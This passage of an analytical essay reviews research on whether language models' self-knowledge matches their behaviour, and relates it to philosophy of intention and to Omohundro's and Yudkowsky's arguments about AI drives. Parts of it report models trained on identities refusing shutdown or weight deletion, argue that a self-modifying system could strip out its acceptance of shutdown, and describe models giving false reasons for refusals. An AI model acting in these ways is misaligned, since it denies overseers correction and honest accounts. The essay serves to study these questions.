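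| None | | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |

The models' refusals closely matched the identity they were trained to have. Models that identified with their weights objected to having them deleted, but mostly accepted a shutdown if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. Models that identified with the running process rejected both, since the process ends either way. The training did not make models more protective in general. Refusals became less common in 14 of the 20 cases where a proposal threatened something other than the trained identity.

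The models must have learned somewhere other than the dialogues to go from "this is when I end" to "I refuse." Under the persona selection model, they may have learned it from their training text, where most characters would rather not end. If so, the two lines of research are compatible, because the character that answers may be generic and changing its description can still change it.

In Hao and Ho's study, however, models only chose among labelled options in hypothetical scenarios, without tools or access to their own weights. By the standards of the self-prediction experiments, these are predictions rather than actual choices. Hao and Ho acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, with one training run for each combination of model and identity. Their results are strong evidence that one of a model's accounts of itself can change another, but much weaker evidence that it would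 change the model's actions.

*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) also relies on models' self-reports. The experimenters gave a model an identity in its system prompt and asked it to rate how much it would like to switch to various others. Models gave their lowest ratings to a self-contradictory identity. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a coherent identity is easier for a text predictor to model. But the options also included a consistent version of the same identity, which would have made the contradictions easy to notice.

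These results seem to conflict with those of Kocielnik and colleagues, whose character descriptions failed to bring behaviour into line. This is possibly because Hao and Ho changed the weights and measured answers about a hypothetical, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues put the descriptions only in the prompt and measured performance on a task. The German replies show that training on descriptions can alter real output, at least for a simple habit. Researchers could test whether it also alters self-protection by giving Hao and Ho's models a simulated computer on which they can copy or delete weight files.

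### What a single run can represent

Binder and colleagues found that a model can learn to predict its own replies better than another model can predict them. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no self-knowledge about rates. There is reason to think the two studies measure different abilities, in which case their results don't conflict.

Take the rate at which a model drops correct answers over N situations, s₁ to s_N. Using π(drop | s) for the probability that it drops its answer in situation s, the rate is

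R = [π(drop | s₁) + π(drop | s₂) + … + π(drop | s_N)] / N

When the model responds to one situation, it computes that situation's contribution to the overall rate, R. A prediction about that response can use the result or the computation leading up to it. But no single response requires the model to compute R, so its activations may contain nothing that a report about R could use. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the weights encode the rate only as a procedure, just as a program that sorts lists need not store how often it swaps two items.

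Existing training results suggest that a model already has the information it needs to predict a single reply, but not the information it needs to predict how often it gives a certain reply. This is an interpretation of those results, not a finding. If it is right, a model should learn to predict single replies quickly, because training only has to connect its reports to information it already has. To predict a rate, the model would have to store a fact, such as a number for a certain type of question, and there is no reason for that fact to carry over to other types. Learning one kind of prediction should therefore help little with the other.

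Results from four models helped suggest this explanation. The researchers trained the models on about 30,000 examples in the style of Binder and colleagues and tested them on both kinds of prediction. They did this to answer the objection that their other attempts to train self-knowledge had been too weak.

| Model | Accuracy on single replies | Most-common-answer baseline | Correlation for rates, from a description |
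|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

All four models became much better at predicting single replies but hardly any better at predicting rates. This is the most direct evidence that the positive and negative findings can both be true.

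The single-run explanation is less certain than the gap itself. Plunkett and colleagues' models learned to make choices using random weights on features such as ceiling height, and could then report those weights fairly well without any training on reports. A weight describes a tendency across many choices, so a strict version of the explanation would seem to rule this out. The two can be reconciled if each run represents the weight but not the rate at which the model picks the larger condo. This may well be the case, because the weight affects every choice about condos, while the rate affects none of them. If so, models might be better at reporting what causes their choices than how often they make them.

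Blandfort and Pawar also suppose that a model shown the exact items already runs them through its own decision process and only has trouble combining the results. The very small self-advantage in those tests fits poorly with this account.

Blandfort and Pawar propose several tests. If the model struggles to combine its predictions for individual items, then asking about each item separately and averaging the answers should work better than asking for one overall rate, even though the information is the same. Having the model write out its answer to each item before predicting would show whether it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted. In an open model, researchers could probe the activations for the rate while the model answers. Finding it would mean that the information is available but the model fails to report it.

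### When training a report changes the behaviour

A developer could try to close the gap by measuring how often a model makes a given choice and fine-tuning the model to report that rate. But the same weights produce both the report and the choice, so the training may also change the rate.

Blandfort and Pawar tried this on four models with yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. They measured each model's acquiescence gap, which is how much more often it affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". These gaps differ a good deal between models, so general knowledge about AI helps little in predicting them. In each training example, the model saw a few questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct response was its own measured rate. The table gives correlations for 40 categories left out of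 training.

| Model | Before training, with its own behaviour | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its original behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

The training worked, but it also changed the models' behaviour. Qwen's predictions fit its behaviour before training better than its behaviour afterwards. Blandfort and Pawar say that the predictions of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describe its old behaviour, but in their table those predictions fit the new behaviour better. We can't tell from a correlation which behaviour the predictions describe, because if training lowered every gap by the same amount, predictions that matched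 the old behaviour exactly would still correlate perfectly with the new behaviour.

The models' improvement was also narrow. On DiscrimEval, which tests demographic effects on decisions, the correlation between self-report and behaviour rose by between 0.04 and 0.41. Some of this rise came from the behaviour becoming more typical, since for three of the four models the average of other models also predicted it better than before. Subtracting the change in that average leaves a gain of between 0.07 and 0.29. The models showed no consistent gain on sycophancy or on predicting exam results.

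A natural remedy is to measure the new behaviour and train again. Whether this works depends on how strongly the behaviour responds to the training. Take an invented model that drops correct answers 40% of the time. Let p be the rate that it learns to report, and suppose that its behaviour after training is

B(p) = 0.1 + 0.375p

Training the model to report 40% changes its actual rate to B(0.4) = 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, or 25%. The 40% figure was correct when the developer wrote the training data, but training on it made it wrong. Blandfort and Pawar define each new round as training the original model afresh on the latest measurements, so only the reported rate p changes between rounds. Training on 25% gives an actual rate of 19.4%, and the next two rounds give 17.3% and 16.5%.

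The rates are approaching a fixed point, where the report and the behaviour agree. Setting B(p) equal to p gives p = 0.1 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.16. The distance from 16% starts at 24 percentage points and is multiplied by 0.375 each round, falling to 9, then 3.4, then 1.3.

This works because the slope, 0.375, is between −1 and 1. With B(p) = 1.5p − 0.08, the fixed point is still 16%, but a model that starts by reporting 18% goes to 19%, 20.5% and 22.8%, moving further away each time. If the slope is negative, the rate jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other, and the jumps shrink only if the slope is between −1 and 0. Real behaviour may not follow a straight line, in which case the slope near the fixed point is what matters.

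Predictions of single replies may suffer less from this problem. In Binder and colleagues' changed-behaviour test, such predictions partly followed the new behaviour without retraining, whereas a stored rate has no obvious way to update.

The slope also shows how much a match between report and behaviour depends on the report governing the behaviour. If the slope were zero, the figure in the training data would have no effect on the behaviour, and a second round would make the report exactly right. If B(p) were equal to p, every report would be correct because the model would act at whatever rate it had learned to report. Between these cases, a report can match partly because training on it changed the behaviour. The invented model ends up correctly reporting 16%, but it dropped correct answers 40% of the time before anyone trained it to describe itself. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round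 of training on measured rates, so the slope for any real model is unknown.

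## Theories that tie self-knowledge to agency

When training a model to report how often it does something also changes how often it does it, the report comes true partly because of the training. Philosophers have long described something similar in people. Someone who says "I'm going to take a walk" is usually stating a decision rather than guessing, and that decision also leads her to walk. If people normally know their future actions in this way, a being that can state its own decisions should mostly act as it says. Two arguments from AI theory support a similar expectation for a different reason, which is that a system that examines itself finds and removes its inconsistencies.

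### Anscombe's shopping list

In *Intention*, the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how the speaker would answer the question "Why?". A speaker who says she is going to be sick will answer with evidence, such as nausea, so her statement is an estimate. If she says she is going to take a walk, she will answer with a reason for walking, such as wanting some air, so her statement expresses an intention.

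Anscombe's best-known example is a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say butter, but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word in his record, but the shopper can't correct his by changing his list, because his mistake was in what he bought.

So when a person doesn't do what she said she would, her statement turns out false, but the mistake can be in what she did. In other cases she may have been lying or have changed her mind, and sometimes the list itself is at fault. Anscombe imagines a man in Oxford whose shopping list includes tackle for catching sharks. If he came home without it, the fault would be in the list rather than in his shopping.

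Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, warns against treating the two lists as mirror images, although many philosophers do. On his reading, a belief is a state of mind judged by its truth, whereas an action is an event judged by its success.

Anscombe connects the example with how people know what they are doing. A man who is asked what he is doing can answer "Opening the window" without checking. If he had to watch himself to find out, he would be in the detective's position. Anscombe calls this knowledge without checking practical knowledge and describes it as "the cause of what it understands". Practical knowledge also requires some consistency, since a person can't be doing one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first won't lead to the second.

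Her account must allow for people who intend one thing and expect another. A prisoner may be determined not to talk under torture, yet be as certain as he can be that he will. He can then sincerely say "I'm not going to talk" to express his intention and "I'm going to talk" to express his belief. Only the second statement is a prediction, and it may well be the more accurate one.

The usual objection comes from Donald Davidson. A man presses hard on a sheet of paper, trying to make ten carbon copies at once, and has no idea whether the tenth is legible. If it is, he made it intentionally, yet he didn't know that he was making it. Anscombe herself raises a related problem about a man who directs a building project without seeing it and whose workers ignore his orders. Many readers take her answer to be that his knowledge is in some sense independent of what happens. Ozaltun considers this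 a misreading and holds that practical knowledge is knowledge of what happens. On that view, the director doesn't know what is being built, however clear his plan is.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) asks why people have a special authority about their own attitudes and plans. His answer is that they usually settle such questions instead of looking them up. His argument runs roughly as follows:

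1. A person who wonders what she will do can treat this as a question about evidence or as a question about what to do.
2. Normally she treats it as the second and answers it by weighing reasons for and against the act.
3. Reaching an answer makes up her mind, so stating the answer commits her to it.
4. Her authority therefore comes from her responsibility for the decision. She doesn't need a better view of herself than other people have.

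Someone who only forecasts her own conduct has lost this authority, even if the forecast is right. She predicts her next action as a colleague might, treating it as something that will happen to her, which Moran calls estrangement.

He tests the idea on Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop gambling and now stands in front of the table. If the gambler asks how strong his resolution is, he is treating it as one more fact about his psychology, and his record suggests that it will fail. But the resolution binds him only as long as he still stands by his reasons for it. Ignoring the record would also be a kind of self-deception, so he needs both points of view. His commitment can be entirely sincere even if a bookmaker would predict his behavior more accurately than he would.

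A common objection is that making up one's mind may not reveal the attitudes one already has. Brie Gertler argues that a person who considers whether something is true may form a new belief without finding out what she believed before. The same could happen with conduct. A manager might conclude that her deputy deserves her trust, say so sincerely, and go on checking all his work. Moran can describe her as estranged from the habit of checking, but no one can tell from her statement what she will do.

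In *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'* (2004), Moran also observes that the shopping list most directly fits what he calls practical foreknowledge, which concerns what one is going to do. Knowing what one is doing now, such as opening a window, is a different problem because the claim is already about events in the world.

### Acting so as to make sense

David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) gives self-prediction a larger part in producing the act. He begins with a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't say what he is doing. The man still knows many facts about himself, such as that he is walking and which street he is on, but he can't tell from them what he is up to, and he stops until he remembers.

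Velleman explains this by a standing desire to know and understand what one is doing. Once a woman expects to walk to the bank, she would be puzzled by her own behaviour if she walked anywhere else, so the expectation gives her an additional motive to go there. Because she knows this, she can expect to go before she has evidence that she will. Velleman identifies intentions with these self-fulfilling expectations. The additional motive can only tip the balance among things she is able to do and already has some motive for doing.

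On this theory, people act consistently with their picture of themselves, whatever that picture is. If a man thinks he never finishes anything, abandoning his next project will also make sense to him. He predicts himself accurately and his conduct fits his self-description, but he may still fail at everything he tries to do.

In Michael Bratman's best-known counterexample, he intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but he is absent-minded and knows that he may well cycle straight past. If he can intend to stop without believing that he will, then an intention isn't an expectation. A defender could say that he only intends to *try* to stop, though people don't ordinarily describe such plans that way. Critics also doubt that the desire for self-understanding is strong enough to compete with hunger or fear.

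### Predicting a choice while still making it

If an intention is a kind of prediction, people must be able to predict what they are still deciding. The decision theorist Isaac Levi denied that they can, with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Suppose Ada is choosing between a concert and an evening at home. If she is certain that she will take the better option and has worked out that the concert is better, she is also certain that she won't stay at home. Levi holds that an act is an option for her only if, as far as she knows, she might perform it. Staying at home is therefore no longer an option, so the rule "choose the better one" doesn't exclude anything.

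Wolfgang Spohn also made a second argument, which applies even to uncertain predictions. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it, but a bet on her own choice can change that choice. Say Ada values the concert at $12 and the evening at home at $10. She is offered a bet that costs $1 and pays $5 if she stays at home. Taking the bet and staying in gives her 10 + 5 − 1 = $14, which is more than the $12 she gets by refusing the bet and going out, so she stays in. If the stakes are a tenth as large, betting and staying in gives her only 10 + 0.50 − 0.10 = $10.40, so she refuses the bet and goes to the concert. Whether she takes the bet therefore depends on the size of the prize, even when the odds are the same.

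Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, concluded that these arguments do not rule out self-prediction. The bets in the example show only that one way of measuring Ada's probability fails, and she may still assign a probability to her choice. James Joyce defended a stronger position in the same year, arguing that a person who is deliberating can have beliefs about her own acts. She needn't fit those beliefs to the earlier evidence as an observer would, because she knows that her acts will follow her decision. Ada might start out 70% confident that she will choose the concert and revise that figure as she deliberates.

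Joyce's reply seems better to me, since being sure you won't do something is different from being unable to do it. But the reply gives no special authority to a forecast Ada makes before she starts deliberating. At that stage her decision can't support the forecast, so she has to rely on the same sort of evidence as anyone else.

### A system that repairs itself

Philosophers of action mostly had people in mind. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to model and improve themselves. He calls such tendencies drives and says that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His argument, which he sets out briefly in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), has these steps:

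1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Changing its own software affects everything it does afterwards. A good change pays off repeatedly, and an accidental change to its goal does lasting harm.
3. It therefore has reason to understand itself in detail and make its goals explicit before it changes anything.
4. In examining itself, it will find irrationalities that could waste its resources.
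5. It has an incentive to remove these, if doing so isn't too expensive.
6. A system with none left would behave as if it maximised expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The simplest irrationality is a circular preference. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If each drive costs $10, this person spends $30 on a full circuit and ends up where they started.

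Omohundro also explains in the talk why he expects more consistency from such systems than from animals. A bird once mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution would have removed this weakness only if such bumpers had been common while the species was evolving. A self-improving system could look for weaknesses in itself that nothing has exposed yet.

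Omohundro concedes that a system would change its goals in a few cases. One, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves deterrence. To use invented numbers, suppose a system would lose 10 units if attacked and another 3 if it retaliated, so its present goals give it no reason to retaliate. Its rivals know this, and the chance of an attack is 50%, so its expected loss is 5. If the system made itself value revenge and proved this to its rivals, the chance might fall to 5%, and the expected loss to 0.05 × 13 = 0.65. Good self-knowledge would then lead the system to adopt a goal it didn't have before.

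The step from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility has drawn the most criticism. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, reconstructs it as the claim that an agent that decides any other way can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss, which a competent system would probably avoid. But the traveller could avoid the loss and keep his circular preferences by remembering where he has been and refusing the third drive. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* questions an earlier step. A program might make intelligent decisions without an explicit goal in its design, and it's unclear why such a program would try to work out what its goals are.

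### Properties a system would choose to keep

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument about reflective stability. A property of an AI system is reflectively stable if the system preserves it when it has the choice to modify itself, according to a definition that *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) credits to him.

The argument for stable goals is that a system judges a proposed change to itself by its current goals. A successor with different goals would usually do worse by the current ones, so the system rejects the change. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Over repeated modifications, the system should lose the properties it would rather not have and keep those it endorses.

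Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI's values to become stable as soon as it could change itself. In a 2008 essay quoted in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, he describes an AI that first improves itself haphazardly, so its values may drift. Only later can it guarantee the results of its changes, "at which point its values freeze (forever)". Until then, a system could examine and rewrite itself without becoming more consistent.

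A system that makes itself more consistent may lose properties its developers wanted it to keep. Suppose developers train a system to pursue some goal and also to accept being switched off. If it would achieve less of its goal when switched off, it has a reason to remove its disposition to accept shutdown. Doing so would make it more consistent, but its developers could no longer rely on it to accept being switched off. According to Lucassen and colleagues, early research failed to find a utility function that pursued an outside goal, was indifferent to shutdown and was also reflectively stable.

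Lucassen and colleagues describe how reflection could destabilise a system even without access to its own code. They treat an agent's plan as a stack, with broad aims at the top and immediate steps at the bottom. A good planner "steps back" to rethink a higher item when doing so would change what it does next. If one of the highest items is an aim the agent would give up on examination, a poor planner may never examine it and so keep acting on it, while a better planner eventually drops it and may then change its behaviour abruptly. They add that such problems aren't obviously present in current language models, though their preliminary tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old, suggested more instability in the more capable model.

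### From self-knowledge to consistency

Omohundro's traveller shows how many premises the repair argument needs besides self-knowledge. Suppose he knows perfectly well that his preferences go in a circle. This will make him consistent only if all of the following also hold:

- *He has a motive.* He must want something that the wasted $30 would have helped him get. If he enjoys driving, he has nothing to repair.
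- *He has the power to change what moves him.* Writing "I no longer prefer Berkeley" in his diary does nothing if the old preference still decides where he drives.
- *He can foresee the effects.* He must be able to tell which change would break the circle without spoiling something he values more.
- *The repair is worth its cost.* If he makes the trip once in ten years, it may not be.
- *The change lasts.* Later revisions must not bring the circle back.

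On Anscombe's, Moran's and Velleman's accounts, the traveller can decide where to go and then go there, without redesigning himself. But whatever settles his statement must also have enough control over his later action. Anscombe's shopper has to shop by his list, and Moran's gambler has to still stand by his reasons when he reaches the table. For Velleman, the desire to make sense to oneself has to be strong enough to affect the choice. Without such control, "I'm going to stop at the bookshop" can be a sincere answer to the question of what to do but an unreliable prediction of what the traveller will do.

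The two groups of theories also involve different kinds of consistency. The philosophers connect what an agent says or intends with what it does. Omohundro's argument is about whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other, so a perfectly consistent agent could still describe itself falsely whenever that served its goals.

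## The argument that self-reflection and consistent agency are separable

Omohundro's traveller could know that his preferences run in a circle and go on driving round it. The experiments on language models suggest a similar separation between knowing oneself and acting consistently. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Language models represent themselves and reason about themselves.
2. Their self-accounts often fail to match their choices.
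3. Their stated rules and reasons often fail to govern their choices.
4. If reflectivity brought consistent agency, these gaps would be absent, or would close as models became better at modelling themselves.
5. So in present systems, reflectivity does not by itself bring consistent agency.

Reflectivity is a system's capacity to represent and reason about its own tendencies, states and choices. A system has consistent agency if its choices fit one stable set of aims across situations and follow from its stated commitments. The argument concludes that reflectivity does not by itself produce consistent agency. Omohundro could accept this, because he expected consistency from systems that can also rewrite themselves and have a reason to do so.

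### Whether models reflect on themselves

Models write about themselves and use what they write. In the contract experiment, they estimated their own chance of success and mostly accepted or declined contracts accordingly. But a model's answers about itself may draw only on general knowledge of AI assistants. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models' predictions about themselves fit other models almost as well as they fit the models that made them.

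People also use general knowledge to reason about themselves. A woman who has read that most diets fail may conclude that hers will fail, even though everything she knows about the subject would apply to anyone. If this counts as reflection, models reflect all the time, but the evidence is much narrower if reflection requires information specific to the thinker. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported random weights that they could not have inferred from general knowledge, and some models can tell that an experimenter has altered their activations. Nobody has shown that either ability helps a model predict its ordinary behavior.

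On the looser standard, the argument shows only that applying a general theory to oneself doesn't produce consistent behaviour, which few people would have expected it to do. The system Omohundro describes finds its flaws by examining its own workings in detail, so the argument counts against his view only where models have specific knowledge of themselves. Those are the cases with the least evidence about how models behave.

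### Whether the same self answers and acts

According to the persona explanation, the Assistant character may predict what a model will do while something else in the network helps determine what it does. The prediction could then be false even though the Assistant has not misdescribed its own conduct. Similarly, if a company's press office announces that the company always refunds damaged goods, but the staff who handle returns refuse half the claims, the announcement is false although no single person has misdescribed their own conduct.

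Characters can also differ in what they choose. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that uses a model's activations to predict which of two tasks the model will pick. The experiments used two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. The probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones when the model answered as the Assistant, and above them when the model played an evil character. The probe trained on the Assistant's choices also predicted other characters' choices. Adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model read a task strongly affected which task it completed. So the characters have different preferences but seem to share some of the computation behind their choices.

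This objection weakens the claim that models are wrong about themselves, because the self that predicts a choice may not be the one that makes it. But it doesn't show that models act consistently. A customer with a broken kettle cares whether the company does what its press office promised, and if other departments ignore that promise, the company isn't acting consistently. Someone could reply that the agent is the character the model plays, not the whole model, but they would then have to show that the same character makes both the prediction and the choice.

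### How much of the gap is measurement error

Some reported gaps come from the experimenter's methods. In the poker study, for example, most of the apparent contradictions between decision and action were errors in a text search. A model's answer of "never" may also be a policy when the experimenter wanted a frequency.

That second correction doesn't help the model much. A man who announces a policy of never giving way, and then gives way a third of the time, hasn't kept to his policy, even if he made no false forecast. The mismatch now raises the question of whether his statements govern his actions.

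The evidence on that question is weaker. Most tests put the statement and the action in separate conversations, so the statement could not have affected the action. The clearest failures, in poker and in the button game, involved rules that the experimenters had supplied. None of these studies took a rule that a model had adopted for itself, reversed it in the model's context and measured what changed. The evidence therefore supports the claim that stated rules often fail to govern what models do, but not that they usually fail when a model has just stated them.

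### A wrong account of consistent choices

Even a well-established mismatch between a model's predictions and its choices doesn't show that the choices conflict with each other. A hypothetical model might book hotels and answer questions about how it chooses them.

| | Choices consistent | Choices inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-account accurate | It always books the cheapest room, and says so. | It books A over B, B over C and C over A, and says that its preferences go in a circle. |
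| Self-account inaccurate | It always books the cheapest room, but says that it goes by guest reviews. | It books A over B, B over C and C over A, but says that it always books the cheapest room. |

The model that credits the reviews would fail any test of self-knowledge, but anyone could predict its next booking after watching it for a day. The model that correctly reports its circular preferences would pass the same test, even though those preferences are as inconsistent as those of Omohundro's traveller.

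Consistent agency, as defined, requires that a model's choices follow from its statements and that they fit a single set of aims. The experiments on predictions and explanations mostly test only the first requirement and leave the second open. To test the second, researchers have to examine the choices without relying on the model's account of them.

### Stable preferences with limited effects

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. They then tried to fit a utility to each outcome, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model prefers x to y is

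P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x's mean is 1 point higher and both variances are 0.5, the distance is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. No set of means can fit strongly circular preferences.

A model that answered at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets. Larger models were also more decisive.

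These were answers to hypothetical questions, so they may show only that the models had consistent opinions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. The models still had stable preferences. For example, they avoided tedious tasks and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

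A consistent agent's preferences should also affect what it does elsewhere. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested this with five unnamed frontier models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* Each model compared 72 potential donation recipients in pairs and ranked 36 of them directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of .91 to .92. The researchers then measured whether the preferences predicted other behaviour in separate conversations.

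| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to choose | Correlation of .94 to .98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of .80 to .91 in all five |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (.57 to .83) |
| Accuracy on reading questions, with a donation for correct answers | Higher for preferred recipients in two models, lower in one, no clear relation in two |
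| Success on longer tasks with tools, for the same reward | No detectable relation |

The advice results are the strongest but the least surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. In the reading test, the gap between the most and least preferred recipients was under one percentage point. The test on longer tasks used only ten recipients for each model, and Slama and colleagues warn that it could have missed a small effect.

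The refusal data also include a real case like that of the hotel model that attributes its choice to the reviews. Models sometimes refused to answer a reading question because, they said, answering would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that they refused because of the recipient.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the missing effect with a larger experiment on seven models. They first fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices about matters such as saving lives in different countries, and the rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. Then they asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. They told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low.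 Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the reward made no detectable difference. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing the essays. But the models could write better when the prompt urged them to make an effort, and those entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without the urging. Telling a model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped (61.2%). Entries got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, winning 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

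Models could be consistent even if their preferences don't affect their work. A civil servant may vote for one party and still process everyone's forms with equal care, because her commitment to ignore her preferences at work is stronger than the preferences themselves. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences on performance. This would explain why a model doesn't do worse work for a recipient it ranks low, but not why a model that claims to value saving a thousand lives doesn't do its best work for that outcome and can do better when simply asked to try harder.

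Results from economic games are similar. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from models' answers with their choices in the final round of several games, when there is no later round to plan for. The two differed most consistently on the model's own payoff.

Researchers can also infer aims from decisions without asking for them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then calculate which costs would make those decisions the best ones. Suppose an invented model recommends treatment whenever it thinks a patient is more than 25% likely to be ill. At exactly 25%, the expected costs of the two mistakes must be equal:

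0.25 × cost of missing an illness = 0.75 × cost of needless treatment

A model that diagnoses an illness whenever its probability exceeds 25% acts as if missing the illness were three times as bad as a false alarm. If its threshold is 25% for one patient and 60% for another who doesn't differ in any relevant way, no single weighting of the two errors fits its decisions.

This evidence suggests that models' choices are highly consistent within one kind of question but much less consistent across different kinds. A model can rank 72 recipients in nearly the same order whenever someone asks, even though the ranking has little or no effect on its work.

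### Errors that change from run to run

Consistency can also mean that a system does the same thing when the same situation recurs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess". They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

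error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all since superseded, and the tasks included science questions and programming. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split each question's answers into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were more incoherent. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected. Even with accurate self-knowledge, a model that varies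 this much could not correctly predict its answers by naming a single response.

The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones coherence stayed flat or fell slightly as size increased.

Critics object mainly to the word "incoherent". If a model passes a programming test with probability q, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, its average squared error is 1 − q, of which (1 − q)² is bias² and q(1 − q) is variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, which here equals q. So a model that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while one that passes one time in ten has 0.1. The better model is rated far less coherent because its few failures are not systematic.

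In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that a model can make almost no errors and still have highly incoherent ones, and that a rock would count as extremely coherent by the paper's measure. A reply from the paper's side conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure lumps together failures with different causes.

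The criticism doesn't undermine the finding about length, because that finding held at similar accuracy. But it concerns repeated attempts at one task, while Mazeika and colleagues' finding concerns whether choices between many outcomes are consistent with one another. A model could rank outcomes the same way every time and still fail at a long programming task in a different way on each attempt.

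### Whether better self-knowledge would close the gap

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. A chatbot ordinarily cannot change its own weights, so Omohundro wouldn't expect its self-knowledge to close the gaps between its predictions and its choices. The gaps therefore provide little evidence about a system that can redesign itself or its successors.

Present models do have some ability to make their conduct match their self-descriptions, though. They can write themselves an instruction and act with it in context, and text in the context can control a choice, as it did in the maze. But they may lack an incentive to do this, because ordinary training doesn't reward it.

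A second objection is that the gap may close with scale. Mazeika and colleagues found more coherent preferences in more capable models, as did *AI Revealed Preferences*. A commenter on RobertM's post adds that AI companies are deliberately training models to stay on course through longer tasks, and that a system that keeps reversing its decisions can't finish such tasks.

These trends may well make models more consistent, but they don't show that self-knowledge would be the cause. Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable improvement in self-prediction in frontier models. If preferences become more coherent while self-prediction stays poor, consistency is growing without much help from self-knowledge, as one would expect if the two are separable. The comparison is loose because it combines different models and tests, and Blandfort and Pawar's data don't rule out a moderate improvement in self-prediction.

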